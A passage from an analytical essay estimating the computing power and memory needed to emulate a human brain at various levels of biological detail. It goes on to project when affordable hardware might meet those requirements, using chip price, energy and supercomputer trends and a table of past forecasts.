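Two rows don't quite match the product of their factors. For the spiking network, 10^15 connections times 10 operations times 1,000 steps is 10^19, ten times the printed figure. For electrophysiology, Sandberg and Bostrom divide the neurons into 10^15 compartments, short sections that each have a single voltage. They list 1,000 operations per compartment per millisecond, which comes to 10^21 a second, but they get 10^22 by counting those 1,000 operations at each of 10,000 steps per second. With both corrections, electrophysiology needs 100 times as much computing as a spiking network instead of 10,000 times. They call their inputs "quite debatable" and claim only rough orders of magnitude, but a factor of 100 shifts a forecast by years.

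Simulating a brain at the level of electrophysiology, rather than as a spiking network, mostly adds arithmetic. It needs only a quarter more memory, because the spiking network already has to store something for every synapse.

The estimates in the chemical rows may be far too high. Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10,000 updates per second for every metabolite and protein, though they note that gene activity changes over minutes to hours and could be updated less often. Updating the metabolite model's 10^18 concentrations once per second would take 10^21 FLOP/s instead of 10^25. Some chemistry inside neurons takes less than a millisecond, so a real model would need an amount between the two.

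These figures can exceed 10^21 FLOP/s, an amount Carlsmith thinks is unlikely to be needed for the brain's tasks. His energy argument concerns the information the brain processes, whereas a molecular model uses most of its arithmetic to calculate where molecules go, whether or not their movements affect thought.

### What the workshop participants thought necessary

In an informal poll, participants at the 2007 workshop roughly agreed that the level of detail needed lies between spiking networks and metabolites, or 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s in the table. Two were more optimistic about simpler models. Two others thought that a model might need to include protein complexes or even their locations, at least initially.

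Fiala thought that a spiking network was the least detailed model that could capture what is specific to one brain. He expected that fully accounting for the effects of ion channels, protein changes and unreliable synapses would require modeling the brain at the metabolite level or finer. The poll is a useful record of what a small group of specialists believed in 2007, but none of them had a working emulation to test their answer on, and the range they agreed on spans seven orders of magnitude.

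The first emulation may also need more computing than later ones, because researchers may have to include many unnecessary details until they learn which ones matter. The two participants who wanted to include protein complexes expected mature emulations to run mostly as spiking networks or electrophysiological models. A forecast of the first human emulation should therefore allow for some computing spent on unnecessary detail, while a forecast of affordable uploading can assume that engineers have had time to simplify the models.

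A copied brain also needs a body and surroundings, real or simulated, to give it something to sense and do. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a detailed simulated body would need about 10^14 FLOP/s, and that an environment convincing to all the senses would need several times that. Together they would need less than a thousandth of the spiking network's 10^18 FLOP/s.

### The cost of one neuron

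The large totals are easier to judge when built up from a single cell. The leaky integrate-and-fire model, one of the simplest that produces spikes, treats the neuron as a leaky container of charge. Its voltage u follows

τ × du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R × I

where I is the incoming current, R is the membrane's resistance, u_rest is the resting voltage, and τ sets how quickly charge leaks away. When u reaches a threshold, the program records a spike and resets the voltage. Each update takes a handful of additions and multiplications. Zanichelli and colleagues give 4 to 40 operations per neuron per millisecond, which is what four operations per update come to with steps of 1 millisecond and of a tenth of a millisecond.

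Eugene Izhikevich's 2003 model adds a second variable that represents the cell's recovery after firing. By adjusting four parameters, a modeler can make the simulated cell fire regularly, in bursts or in several other patterns seen in real neurons. Simulating one millisecond takes about 10 to 40 operations with coarse time steps and can take hundreds or thousands with finer ones. The model's behavior can also shift when the step size changes.

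The Hodgkin-Huxley model, published in 1952 from experiments on the squid's giant nerve fiber, tracks a neuron's voltage and how far its sodium and potassium ion channels have opened or closed. In a 2004 comparison of models, Izhikevich estimated that it takes 1,200 operations per millisecond and counted 19 features of real firing that it can reproduce. His own model can reproduce 21 and takes 13 operations per millisecond. It imitates the spikes without representing the channels that cause them, so an emulation could use it only if the channels matter solely because of the spikes they produce.

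A Hodgkin-Huxley unit has a single voltage for the whole cell. To represent dendrites, a modeler divides the neuron into compartments, gives each its own voltage and channels, and lets current flow between neighbors. Each compartment takes about as much computing as a whole single-voltage neuron. Multiplying the operations per neuron per millisecond by 86 billion neurons and 1,000 milliseconds gives the speed needed to run a human brain's neurons in real time, not counting synapses.

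| Neuron model | Operations per neuron per millisecond | All neurons, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 4–40 | 3×10^14 to 3×10^15 |
| Izhikevich, coarse steps | 10–40 | 9×10^14 to 3×10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | 1,200 | 10^17 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, 5 compartments | 6,000 | 5×10^17 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, 10,000 compartments | 12 million | 10^21 |

The number of compartments affects the total more than anything else in the table. Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10,000 per neuron, about one for each synapse, because dendrites branch so often that a faithful model has to divide them into pieces no longer than 10 micrometers. Zanichelli and colleagues think two to five are enough in many situations to capture how the dendrites and the cell body affect each other. Using 10,000 compartments instead of 5 multiplies the total by 2,000.

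Linssen and Koene (2025) point out in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* that the error in a simplified neuron model grows gradually as modelers remove more detail. They can reduce a microscope reconstruction with thousands of compartments to a smaller model that responds to inputs in nearly the same way. There is no established rule for where to stop, and the answer also depends on which inputs the modeler uses for the comparison, since a simplified neuron might respond correctly to simple patterns of spikes but wrongly to complicated ones.

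Time steps cause a similar problem. Halving the step typically doubles the computing, but steps that are too long can make neurons in a simulated network start firing together for no biological reason. Sandberg and Bostrom think it safest to use steps shorter than 0.4 to 1.4 milliseconds to capture the timing of spikes, and they note that ion channels open in about a tenth of a millisecond.

### The cost of the synapses

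The simplest model of a synapse only adds a fixed weight when a spike arrives. Many models use an alpha function, a curve that roughly matches the gradual rise and fall of a real response. The Tsodyks-Markram model also represents short-term fatigue. It gives the synapse a limited stock of resources that spikes use up and that recovers over time, so a rapid series of spikes can have a weaker effect than the same spikes spread out.

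As with estimates for the brain's tasks, the computing needed depends mainly on whether the program updates synapses while no spike is arriving. A time-based simulation of the kind Zanichelli and colleagues describe updates every synapse about every tenth of a millisecond. With 1.7×10^14 synapses, even one operation per update requires 1.7×10^18 FLOP/s. That is at least 500 times what all the neurons need in a leaky integrate-and-fire model.

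*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 forum memo written with an AI model, estimates that a model of the human brain with five compartments per neuron and Tsodyks-Markram synapses would need 1.4×10^19 FLOP/s, based on the methods of Zanichelli and colleagues. Synapses account for 98 percent of this, which works out to about eight operations per synapse per update. The remaining 2 percent works out to about 650 operations per compartment per millisecond, which is within the usual range for Hodgkin-Huxley models.

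An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. If each neuron fires once per second and each spike takes ten operations per synapse, the brain's synapses need 1.7×10^15 FLOP/s. Adding leaky integrate-and-fire neurons brings the total to at most about 5×10^15 FLOP/s, well inside the range of 10^13 to 10^17 that Carlsmith gives for the brain's tasks. A copy therefore doesn't necessarily need more computing than a machine with the brain's abilities. It would need far more than that range if a faithful copy required many compartments per neuron, detailed chemistry, or constant updates of every synapse.

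Event-driven programs have to track which spikes are due where, and in a dense, busy network this can cancel the savings. They also suit Hodgkin-Huxley neurons badly, because the voltages of these neurons change continuously. Sandberg and Bostrom report that including electrical synapses also makes the computation much heavier. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore update the five-compartment neurons at fixed time steps and treat only the synapses as events, which still cuts the total computation by orders of magnitude.

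In *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, Wang and Aimone (2024), of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, explain that synapses take most of the computing in today's large simulations. Modeling randomness would require still more, because each synapse is an independent source of it. Wang and Aimone expect the balance to change as models become more realistic, and suggest that adding learning and dendrites might eventually make neurons need more computing than synapses. The figures above are consistent with this for dendrites, since neurons with 10,000 compartments need 10^21 FLOP/s, about 70 times as much as time-based synapses.

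### Estimates for a worm, a fly, a mouse and a human

Zanichelli and colleagues calculated computing requirements for four animals under two sets of assumptions. The simpler set uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and alpha-function synapses, and the more detailed set uses five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons and Tsodyks-Markram synapses. Both use 16-bit numbers and count only the arithmetic in the equations, so they do not allow for inefficient software or time spent moving data.

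The table's figure for each animal uses the more detailed model's computing requirements per neuron and per synapse, which are derived from the forum memo's total. The figures assume time-based updates.

| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | FLOP/s for the five-compartment model | Hardware, according to Zanichelli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | 6,200 | 1.5×10^9 | Within reach of a modern graphics chip |
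| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 5×10^7 | 4×10^12 | Within reach of a modern graphics chip |
| Mouse | 7×10^7 | 2×10^11 | 2×10^16 | A small cluster of chips |
| Human | 8.6×10^10 | 1.7×10^14 | 1.4×10^19 | A cluster near the scale of xAI's Colossus |

Published figures for the mouse disagree. The website for *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives 5 to 10 petaflops for a mouse and about 10 exaflops for a human, which is close to the table. The full report gives 0.1 petaflops for a mouse, based on 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s per neuron. That can't include time-based synapses, because a mouse neuron has about 3,000 of them, and updating each one 10,000 times a second takes at least 30 million operations a second. The 0.1 petaflops figure is plausible for the neurons alone, or for a model that updates synapses only when spikes arrive.

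Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, built the Colossus cluster from 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Zanichelli and colleagues put its theoretical speed at more than 100 exaflops with 16-bit numbers, about seven times what the five-compartment human model requires. But much of an H100's speed comes from circuits that only multiply matrices, and the forum memo argues that brain simulations can't use them. The memo gives the chip's usable speed as 67 teraflops with 32-bit numbers. At that speed, the cluster would supply 6.7 exaflops, enough to run the model at about half the speed of a living brain.

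With event-driven synapses and 16-bit numbers, the memo's requirement falls to between 3×10^17 and 10^18 FLOP/s. Memory then determines the size of the machine, which would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s to model one person's brain. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by Schons, a lead author on the 2025 report, estimates 20,000 chips for a human and 20 for a mouse, but assumes the simplest neurons. Clusters of tens of thousands of chips are no longer unusual. Based on Epoch AI's figures, either of the two largest AI data centers could probably hold several such human models.

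The comparison with Colossus therefore shows that companies already own enough hardware to run a moderately detailed model with as many neurons and synapses as a human brain, but not that they could emulate anyone. Zanichelli and colleagues stress that even the five-compartment version is not an upper bound on the computing needed, because highly detailed neurons could need hundreds of compartments, and that both versions leave out neuromodulators, glia and long-term learning.

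### Learning

A model with fixed synapses can respond to the world but can't form new memories. Sandberg and Bostrom compare such an emulation to a severely confused person with anterograde amnesia. The forum memo's author expects a frozen model to behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. The published estimates of 10^19 FLOP/s and below therefore describe a model that lacks something essential for someone who hopes to live on as an upload.

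Nobody knows how much more computing a copy of a brain would need. Simple learning rules add little. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, for example, a synapse grows stronger if its spike arrives shortly before the receiving neuron fires and weaker if it arrives shortly after, so a simulation has to store only the times of a few recent spikes. But some models of a single synapse track more than 30 chemicals. Storing 30 one-byte values for each of 10^15 synapses would raise the memory of the 2008 spiking network from 8,000 terabytes to about 38,000.

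Sandberg and Bostrom think it very likely that one weight per synapse is too simple, and that a handful of variables would cover most of the changes observed in experiments. About 200 kinds of molecule take part in changing a synapse, but many may be backups for a few basic functions, such as starting a change and maintaining it. This is hard to check over long periods because microscopes that can resolve single synapses deeply enough to map a brain destroy the tissue, so researchers can't follow the same synapses through an intact brain for weeks and compare them with a model.

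The memo argues that the rules for learning need more biological detail than those for firing. People who lose a lot of brain tissue to injury or surgery can often still think and speak, which suggests that moment-to-moment activity tolerates errors. Learning and mood are more easily disturbed. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair memory formation, and so does lost sleep. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might therefore talk normally at first but gradually become a different person, much as long-term drug use can change someone.

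This is a reasonable argument for measuring the chemistry, but a weaker one for simulating it. Linssen and Koene cite a common variant of the gene for COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine in the front of the brain. Studies have linked the variant to better working memory. An emulator might be able to include this effect without modeling the enzyme's molecules, by using the right value for how long dopamine lasts in that person. A molecular difference between people can matter a great deal and still add almost nothing to the computing, if someone has measured it and knows which number in the model to change.

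### Neuromodulators and glia

The same question arises for neuromodulators, the substances that change how whole groups of neurons respond. They almost certainly affect behavior. Zanichelli and colleagues report that worms bred without particular neuropeptides show many behavioral defects, and that in flies these chemicals regulate feeding, aggression and sleep. Neurons have no special mechanism to clear them, so their effects can last much longer than a spike's. An emulation that left them out might behave wrongly even with the right wiring.

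Hormones and other modulatory systems act slowly, so simulating them should take relatively little computing. The main obstacle is that there are hundreds of them, and recording methods cover only a few. Schons lists them among the things an emulation must contain, along with a wiring diagram, accurate neural activity, changes in wiring, and certain cells other than neurons. He writes that no existing brain model has everything on the list.

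Almost no computational brain models simulate glia, and data on them are scarcer than data on neurons, according to a reply to a reader's question in the comments under Schons's essay on Asimov Press. Because so few models include glia, their absence from the computing estimates is very little evidence that a copy could do without them.

Some evidence, however, suggests that modeling the brain at the level of single cells is good enough. Linssen and Koene consider this plausible at first sight, because researchers can already predict and control the spikes of individual neurons quite well. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a review by Herz and colleagues which found that models that divide a neuron into only a few compartments can do most of the computation known to matter biologically, with a possible exception for some nonlinear effects in dendrites. But small errors can spread. Sandberg and Bostrom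 describe experiments in which stimulating a single neuron sometimes influenced an animal's decision about what it sensed.

### Settling the question with tests

Linssen and Koene, of the Carboncopies Foundation for Substrate-Independent Minds, propose choosing the level of detail by testing the results. They define fidelity as how closely the emulation's behavior matches that of the original person or of typical brains. Builders would then look for the highest fidelity that a given budget allows.

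Some of the tests would compare how often neurons fire, how irregular the gaps between spikes are, which cells fire together, and how the network responds to a stimulus. Others would be tests that psychologists give to people, such as the N-back test, in which someone watches a series of letters and has to respond whenever the current letter matches the one shown a fixed number of places earlier. The tests would also cover language, movement, planning, professional skills, and memories that only the original person would have.

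The emulation should match the original person, not score higher. If that person had dyslexia, a faithful emulation should have it too. The proposal therefore differs from the benchmarks used for AI systems, on which any method of getting the right answer will do.

A team could use tests of this kind to compare the scores of the same brain model run with 5 and with 50 compartments per neuron, or with shorter time steps. Researchers have already used tests of visual acuity to compare a detailed model of the primary visual cortex with a simplified one. If adding detail stopped changing the results, that would be evidence that a model needing less computing was enough for the abilities tested.

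Linssen and Koene acknowledge that there is no agreed set of tests or passing score. Nobody can yet read the meaning of a pattern of spikes, so it is hard to say what a mismatch between two networks implies. Becoming an upload might change someone's desires and personality, which would confuse a comparison made years later, so they suggest testing soon after the procedure. They consider even a comprehensive set of tests necessary but not sufficient.

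A wrong model can also score well. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that different sets of parameters can produce similar activity, so a simplified network tuned to match a person's test results might produce them through different internal causes. It would be a simulation, not an emulation, and could fail in situations the tests didn't cover. They therefore also want models tested with deliberate interference, such as switching particular neurons on or off in a living animal and checking whether the model reacts the same way.

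They propose to start with worms, young zebrafish and fruit flies, collecting wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individual animals. Researchers could then find out which biological factors a faithful model of each animal needs. This is the most practical way to narrow the range, because the models are small enough to run many times with different details included. The results won't necessarily apply to people, because a fly lives for weeks, while an upload would have to keep decades of memories and go on learning for as long as it ran.

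Even good tests would leave part of the choice to the customer. Linssen and Koene expect several kinds of emulation at different prices, with some people paying for subtle effects that others would do without. They also worry that poorer people would have to accept cheaper versions that left them mentally impaired. If they are right, the computing needed to upload a person depends on how much difference from the original that person would tolerate.

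## How a computing requirement is turned into a year

Nearly every published year for hardware parity comes from some version of one formula:

year = present year + doubling time × log2(required ÷ available)

"Required" is the estimate for the brain, or for a model of one, in FLOP/s. "Available" is the speed today of the forecaster's chosen machine, such as the fastest supercomputer or whatever $1 million buys. Dividing the first by the second gives the factor by which computers still have to improve. The base-2 logarithm converts that factor into a number of doublings, so a factor of 1,000 is about 10 doublings. Multiplying by the doubling time, the number of years each doubling takes, gives the wait. For example, a machine that has to become eight times faster needs three doublings, which take six years if speeds double every two years. If the machine is already faster than required, the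 logarithm is negative and the formula gives a year in the past.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the method in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), a decade before he co-wrote the emulation roadmap. He started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which ran at 1.5×10^12 operations per second, and tried doubling times of 12 and 18 months.

### What $1 million buys at the end of 2026

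Nvidia sells its newest data-center chip, Rubin, in racks of 72 and lists a rack's speed as 288 petaflops with 16-bit numbers. Morgan Stanley estimates that a large cloud company pays about $7.8 million for a rack, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*. At that price, $1 million buys about 37 petaflops, or 3.7×10^16 FLOP/s. Counting only the chips, at about $55,000 each, would double the speed per dollar, but they can't run without the rack's processors, memory and networking.

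The table counts from the start of 2027 and rounds to the nearest year.

| Requirement, FLOP/s | Example | Doublings needed | Doubling every year | Every 1.5 years | Every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | Carlsmith's best guess for the brain's tasks | None | Already reached | Already reached | Already reached |
| 10^18 | Spiking network | 4.8 | 2032 | 2034 | 2039 |
| 10^22 | Ion channels and voltages in each branch | 18.0 | 2045 | 2054 | 2072 |
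| 10^26 | Proteins and gene activity | 31.3 | 2058 | 2074 | 2105 |

A single Rubin chip, at 4 petaflops, exceeds the 10^15 requirement. Epoch AI's doubling time of 1.7 years, the most recent measured, gives 2035, 2058 and 2080 for the other three requirements.

Bostrom thought Moore's law, the long-running growth in computing power, had little predictive value beyond about fifteen years. Past that point, he argued, forecasters have to consider what is physically feasible, which shows what people could build but not when they will. By his rule, only the dates for 10^18 deserve much trust as extrapolations, because every date for 10^22 and 10^26 is at least 18 years away.

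### How errors move the date

If the computing requirement is wrong by some factor, the predicted date shifts by the doubling time multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of that factor. A thousandfold error is about ten doublings, so it shifts the date by about 10 years if speed doubles every year, 15 years if it doubles every 1.5 years, and 25 years if it doubles every 2.5 years. Bostrom pointed out that raising his own estimate tenfold would add only three to five years. This is why people who disagree widely about how much computing the brain requires can still predict dates within a few decades of each other.

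An error in the doubling time, by contrast, grows with every doubling still to come. Changing the doubling time from 1.5 to 1.7 years delays the 10^18 FLOP/s machine by one year, the 10^22 machine by almost four and the 10^26 machine by more than six. Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence interval for its estimate of the doubling time is 1.4 to 2.3 years. For 10^22 FLOP/s, that interval alone gives dates from 2052 to 2069.

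Uncertainty about the computing requirement compounds uncertainty about the doubling time. The formula gives a date anywhere from 2032 to 2097 for the $1 million machine, using the 2007 workshop's range of 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s and doubling times from 1 to 2.5 years.

The present price matters much less. Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets* puts the rack at up to $8.8 million, which would delay every date by two to five months. Small buyers also pay more than cloud companies. For Nvidia's previous generation, Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index* found a median asking price of $68,035 per chip in an eight-chip server, compared with about $56,000 per chip in a 72-chip rack priced at about $4 million. That difference shifts the dates by less than nine months.

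### Speed on paper and speed in use

The larger problem with "available" is that a machine's speed depends on the kind of arithmetic it does. Rubin's 288 petaflops come from matrix circuits, which brain simulations may be unable to use. For general arithmetic with 32-bit numbers, the same rack is 31 times slower, at 9.4 petaflops, and with 64-bit numbers it is 120 times slower, at 2.4. A brain model that requires general 32-bit arithmetic therefore needs 4.9 more doublings of computing power, which puts the 10^18 FLOP/s machine in 2037, 2042 or 2051, depending on the doubling time. With 64-bit numbers, $1 million doesn't yet buy even 10^15 FLOP/s.

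Programs also rarely reach the speed in the specifications. Computers run Linpack, the test that sets the TOP500 ranking, fast because it mostly multiplies large blocks of numbers that the machine can load in advance. China's LineShine reaches 80 percent of its theoretical peak on Linpack, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). A second test, HPCG, makes processors fetch small pieces of data from scattered places. LineShine ranks first on that test too, but at 22 petaflops, 1 percent of its Linpack speed (TOP500, 2026).

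Simulating spikes also requires access to scattered places in memory, so a brain model may perform more like HPCG than Linpack. A program that ran at 1 percent of the listed speed would reach the requirement 6.6 doublings, or 7 to 17 years, after the formula's date. This is pessimistic because programmers can arrange a brain model's data to suit the machine. Still, Zanichelli and colleagues consider memory capacity and the links between chips, rather than processing power, the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammal brains.

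The same formula works for memory. A Rubin rack holds up to 75 terabytes, counting both the fast memory on the chips and the slower memory beside them, so $1 million buys about 9.6 terabytes. Sandberg and Bostrom's spiking network needs 8,000 terabytes, which is 9.7 doublings away. That is twice as many doublings as it needs for speed, so memory holds it back. Their electrophysiological model needs 10,000 terabytes, which is 10 doublings away, but it is limited by speed, which is 18 doublings away.

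Memory per dollar isn't currently improving as fast as the other trends. The memory in a Rubin rack costs about $2 million, more than five times as much as in the previous generation, partly because the rack holds more of it and partly because AI companies have bid up the price.

### The measured trends

Moore's law is the best-known trend and also the vaguest. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, noted in 1965 that the number of circuits on a chip of a given size was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years from then on. People later applied the name to processor speed, often with a doubling time of 18 months. Bostrom complained that nobody could be sure which quantity or period the law referred to, and he proposed using the name for growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar, which is the measure needed for a forecast.

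Growth in the number of transistors per chip, which Moore's law originally described, has slowed. Nvidia's V100 of 2017 has 21 billion transistors on 815 square millimeters of silicon, and its H100 of 2022 has 80 billion on almost exactly the same area, so the count doubled every 2.6 years.

Epoch AI measures speed per dollar by dividing the total performance of the AI chips that companies bought each quarter by what they paid, in 2025 dollars. It rose by an average of 49 percent a year from early 2023 to the end of 2025, which gives the 1.7-year doubling time. That estimate rests on only twelve quarters. Growth was 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then rose to 100 percent a year when buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives a doubling time of 2.1 years.

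Longer records suggest a slower pace. An older study by Epoch AI found that the price-performance of graphics chips doubled every 2.46 years, or every 2.07 years for the models used in machine learning. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, puts the doubling time at roughly 2.5 years since the early 2010s. The rate also depends on which chips are compared. From Nvidia's P100 of 2016 to its GB300 of 2025, speed per dollar rose 37-fold, a doubling every 1.7 years.

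The top supercomputer speed is growing more slowly than it used to. It doubled about every 1.3 years from the 1997 machine that Bostrom used to Japan's Fugaku in 2020, and about every 2.4 years from Fugaku to LineShine. Tom's Hardware reports that the combined speed of all 500 ranked machines grew by only 4.4 percent between June and November 2026, a rate at which doubling would take eight years. Just 27 machines on the November list were new, the fewest since the ranking began in 1993. According to ITPro, the list's organizers attribute this to AI companies buying up scarce memory and processors rather than to slower technical progress.

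The fastest growth is in AI data centers. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the largest one, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips. Epoch AI also finds that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

| Quantity | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed per dollar, AI chips | 2023–2025 | 1.7 years |
| Speed per dollar, AI chips | Since the early 2010s | About 2.5 years |
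| Speed per watt, leading AI chips | Recent generations | 2.7 years |
| Fastest supercomputer in the TOP500 | 2020–2026 | 2.4 years |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | Since 2024 | 9 months |
| Largest AI data center | Since August 2024 | 7 months |

### Better chips and bigger budgets

The doubling times in the table differ so much because some of them include growing budgets. The speed a buyer can get is the budget multiplied by speed per dollar, so when both grow, their growth rates multiply. In terms of doubling times,

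1 ÷ (combined doubling time) = 1 ÷ (doubling time of speed per dollar) + 1 ÷ (doubling time of the budget)

If speed per dollar doubles every 1.7 years and the budget doubles every year, the computing power it buys doubles every 0.63 years, or about seven and a half months. That is close to the recorded rate for data centers. If the budget stopped growing, the doubling time would be 1.7 years.

According to Epoch AI's quarterly data, spending on AI chips rose from about $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, a factor of 16, while speed per dollar rose by a factor of 2.5. The computing power sold per quarter therefore grew about 40-fold, and spending accounted for three-quarters of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

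*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of more than 500 machines built from 2019 to 2025, found that each year the leading machines' performance grew 2.5-fold while their hardware costs and power use doubled. Performance per chip and the number of chips each grew about 1.6-fold a year. Because the chips also became more expensive, speed per dollar grew only about 1.25-fold a year (2.5 divided by 2), doubling about every three years.

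A project with no firm limit on its budget could therefore reach a requirement decades before a $1 million machine does. Colossus 2 runs at very roughly 1.5×10^21 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, which is 2.7 doublings short of 10^22. At seven months per doubling, an AI data center would pass 10^22 in the second half of 2028. Construction plans imply a somewhat later date. The largest site on Epoch AI's list for January 2028, Meta's Hyperion, should have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s, which would mean a doubling about every eleven months.

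Growth from spending can't go on for as long as growth from better chips might. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page reported in June 2026 that capital spending at five of the biggest American technology companies was on track to exceed their operating cash flow that year, so further growth has to be funded by borrowing or outside investors. If spending on AI chips kept doubling every year from its level at the end of 2025, it would exceed world economic output in about nine years. The seven-month trend therefore can't continue to 2045, though the 2.5-year trend might.

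For uploading, the slower trend is usually the right one, because ordinary people need the price of running a mind to fall.

### What could bend the curve

Much of the past growth in computer speed came from shrinking transistors in a way that no longer works. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed that a smaller transistor could run faster without making the chip hotter. The power a transistor uses is roughly C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is how often it switches. Halving a transistor's dimensions halves C, and engineers could also halve V and double f. Each transistor then used a quarter of the power and took up a quarter of the area, so the power per square millimeter stayed the same.

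Around 2005, chipmakers could no longer keep lowering the voltage as transistors shrank, because transistors leak too much current at much lower voltages. At a fixed voltage, halving the dimensions of transistors fits four times as many on a chip, and each uses half as much power at the same clock speed, so the chip uses twice as much power. Clock speeds have barely increased since 2005, and designers have made chips faster by putting many processors side by side. This suits brain models, in which many neurons update at once, but heat and electricity now limit how much a chip can do.

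Energy efficiency is still improving, but more slowly than speed per dollar has lately. According to NVIDIA, a 100-megawatt site holds 40,000 Rubin chips and runs at 160 exaflops with 16-bit numbers. A 10^22 FLOP/s machine built from the same parts would need more than 6 gigawatts. A 10^26 FLOP/s machine would need over 60,000 gigawatts, more than fifteen times the world's average electricity output.

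Electricity use casts doubt on the faster doubling times over long periods. If speed per dollar doubles every 1.7 years and energy efficiency every 2.7 years, $1 million would buy a machine that runs at 10^22 FLOP/s by 2058, but it would draw 2.4 megawatts. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost about $1.5 million a year, more than the machine itself. If speed per dollar instead doubled every year, $1 million would buy the machine in 2045, but its electricity would cost nearly $38 million a year. For an upload that has to keep running, the trend in energy efficiency eventually matters more than the price of the hardware. Efficiency also has a physical limit. Under Landauer's principle, even a perfectly efficient conventional computer that erased only 16 bits per operation would draw nearly 5 megawatts at 10^26 FLOP/s.

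Money is another constraint on better chips. In the late 1990s, Bostrom put the cost of a modern chip factory at over $2 billion and warned that progress could slow if funding leveled off. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, said in 2024 that its first three factories in Arizona would cost more than $65 billion, or around $22 billion each. Demand for AI now pays for such factories. Brain emulation could not replace that demand, because Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it.

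Emulation projects therefore depend on chips that companies design for AI, and AI has been moving toward less precise numbers. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, and common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Epoch AI thinks most of the easy gains from this are gone. Its price-performance measure multiplies speed by the number of bits, so switching to smaller numbers doesn't by itself raise a chip's score. But its data end in 2025, before Rubin, whose improvements mostly benefit 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. Comparing the H100 at its release price of $34,000 with Rubin at an estimated $55,000 gives very different rates of progress over about four years, depending on the precision used.

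| Type of arithmetic | H100 (2022), petaflops | Rubin (2026), petaflops | Change in speed per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, matrices | 2 | 17.5 | 5.4 times | 1.6 years |
| 16-bit, matrices | 1 | 4 | 2.5 times | 3.1 years |
| 32-bit, general | 0.067 | 0.13 | 1.2 times | 15 years |
| 64-bit, general | 0.034 | 0.033 | 0.6 times | Falling |

Two chips are weak evidence of a trend, and their prices aren't adjusted for inflation. But the usual forecasts assume that a brain model will benefit from the same progress as AI, and for these two chips that is true only if the model can run on 8-bit matrix arithmetic. At 16 bits, with a doubling every three years, the 10^22 machine would cost $1 million around 2081.

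Special-purpose chips could bring dates forward. In Epoch AI's data for late 2025, Google's TPU v6e, a chip designed for AI, offers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. Some of that advantage exists because Google's figure is what it pays its manufacturers, while Nvidia's includes a large profit margin. A gain of this kind also happens only once. A chip that ran brain models 100 times more cheaply than Rubin would bring every date forward by the time 6.6 doublings take, but later progress would depend on the same factories and physics as before.

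Neuromorphic chips are the most specialized candidates. Their circuits act as neurons, with synaptic weights stored alongside, and do most of their work only when a spike arrives, which avoids much of the time and energy spent moving data. Intel's Hala Point, a research machine from 2024, can hold 128 billion synapses and uses at most 2,600 watts. By simple multiplication, about 1,300 of them could hold as many synapses as the human neocortex and would draw around 3.5 megawatts. The chips are built for simplified neurons, so they would help little if a copy needs detailed dendrites or chemistry. FLOP/s is also a poor measure of their speed, because they do almost no work when no spikes arrive, so a forecaster would have to compare machines by synaptic events per second. Intel doesn't sell Hala Point, so there is no price to put into the formula.

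## The published projections and how they have fared

Forecasters have used some version of this formula since the 1970s, and several of their dates have passed. Moravec was among the first, and described his many revisions in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). Bell and Gray, two computer scientists at Microsoft, looked fifty years ahead in *The Revolution Yet to Happen* (1997). The others are Kurzweil; Ian Pearson, who ran the futurology unit at British Telecom; Izhikevich, who devised the two-variable neuron model; and Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts progress in AI.

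| Forecaster, year | Requirement | Machine meant | Predicted date | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1978 | 10^12 operations per second | A million linked chips, costing billions | Late 1980s | Nobody built it |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 | Met by 2020 |
| Bell and Gray, 1997 | 10^15 | Wearable assistant | By 2047 | Not due |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 computer | 2020s | Nearly met for speed, far off for memory |
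| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^14 to 10^17 | Fastest supercomputer | 2004–2008 and 2015–2024 | Met in 2005 and 2018 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | $1,000 computer | About 2020 | Missed, about 180 times short |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Uploading, then the Singularity | Not one machine | Late 2030s, then 2045 | Not due |
| Pearson, 2005 | One human brain | PlayStation 5 | The console's release (2020) | Missed |
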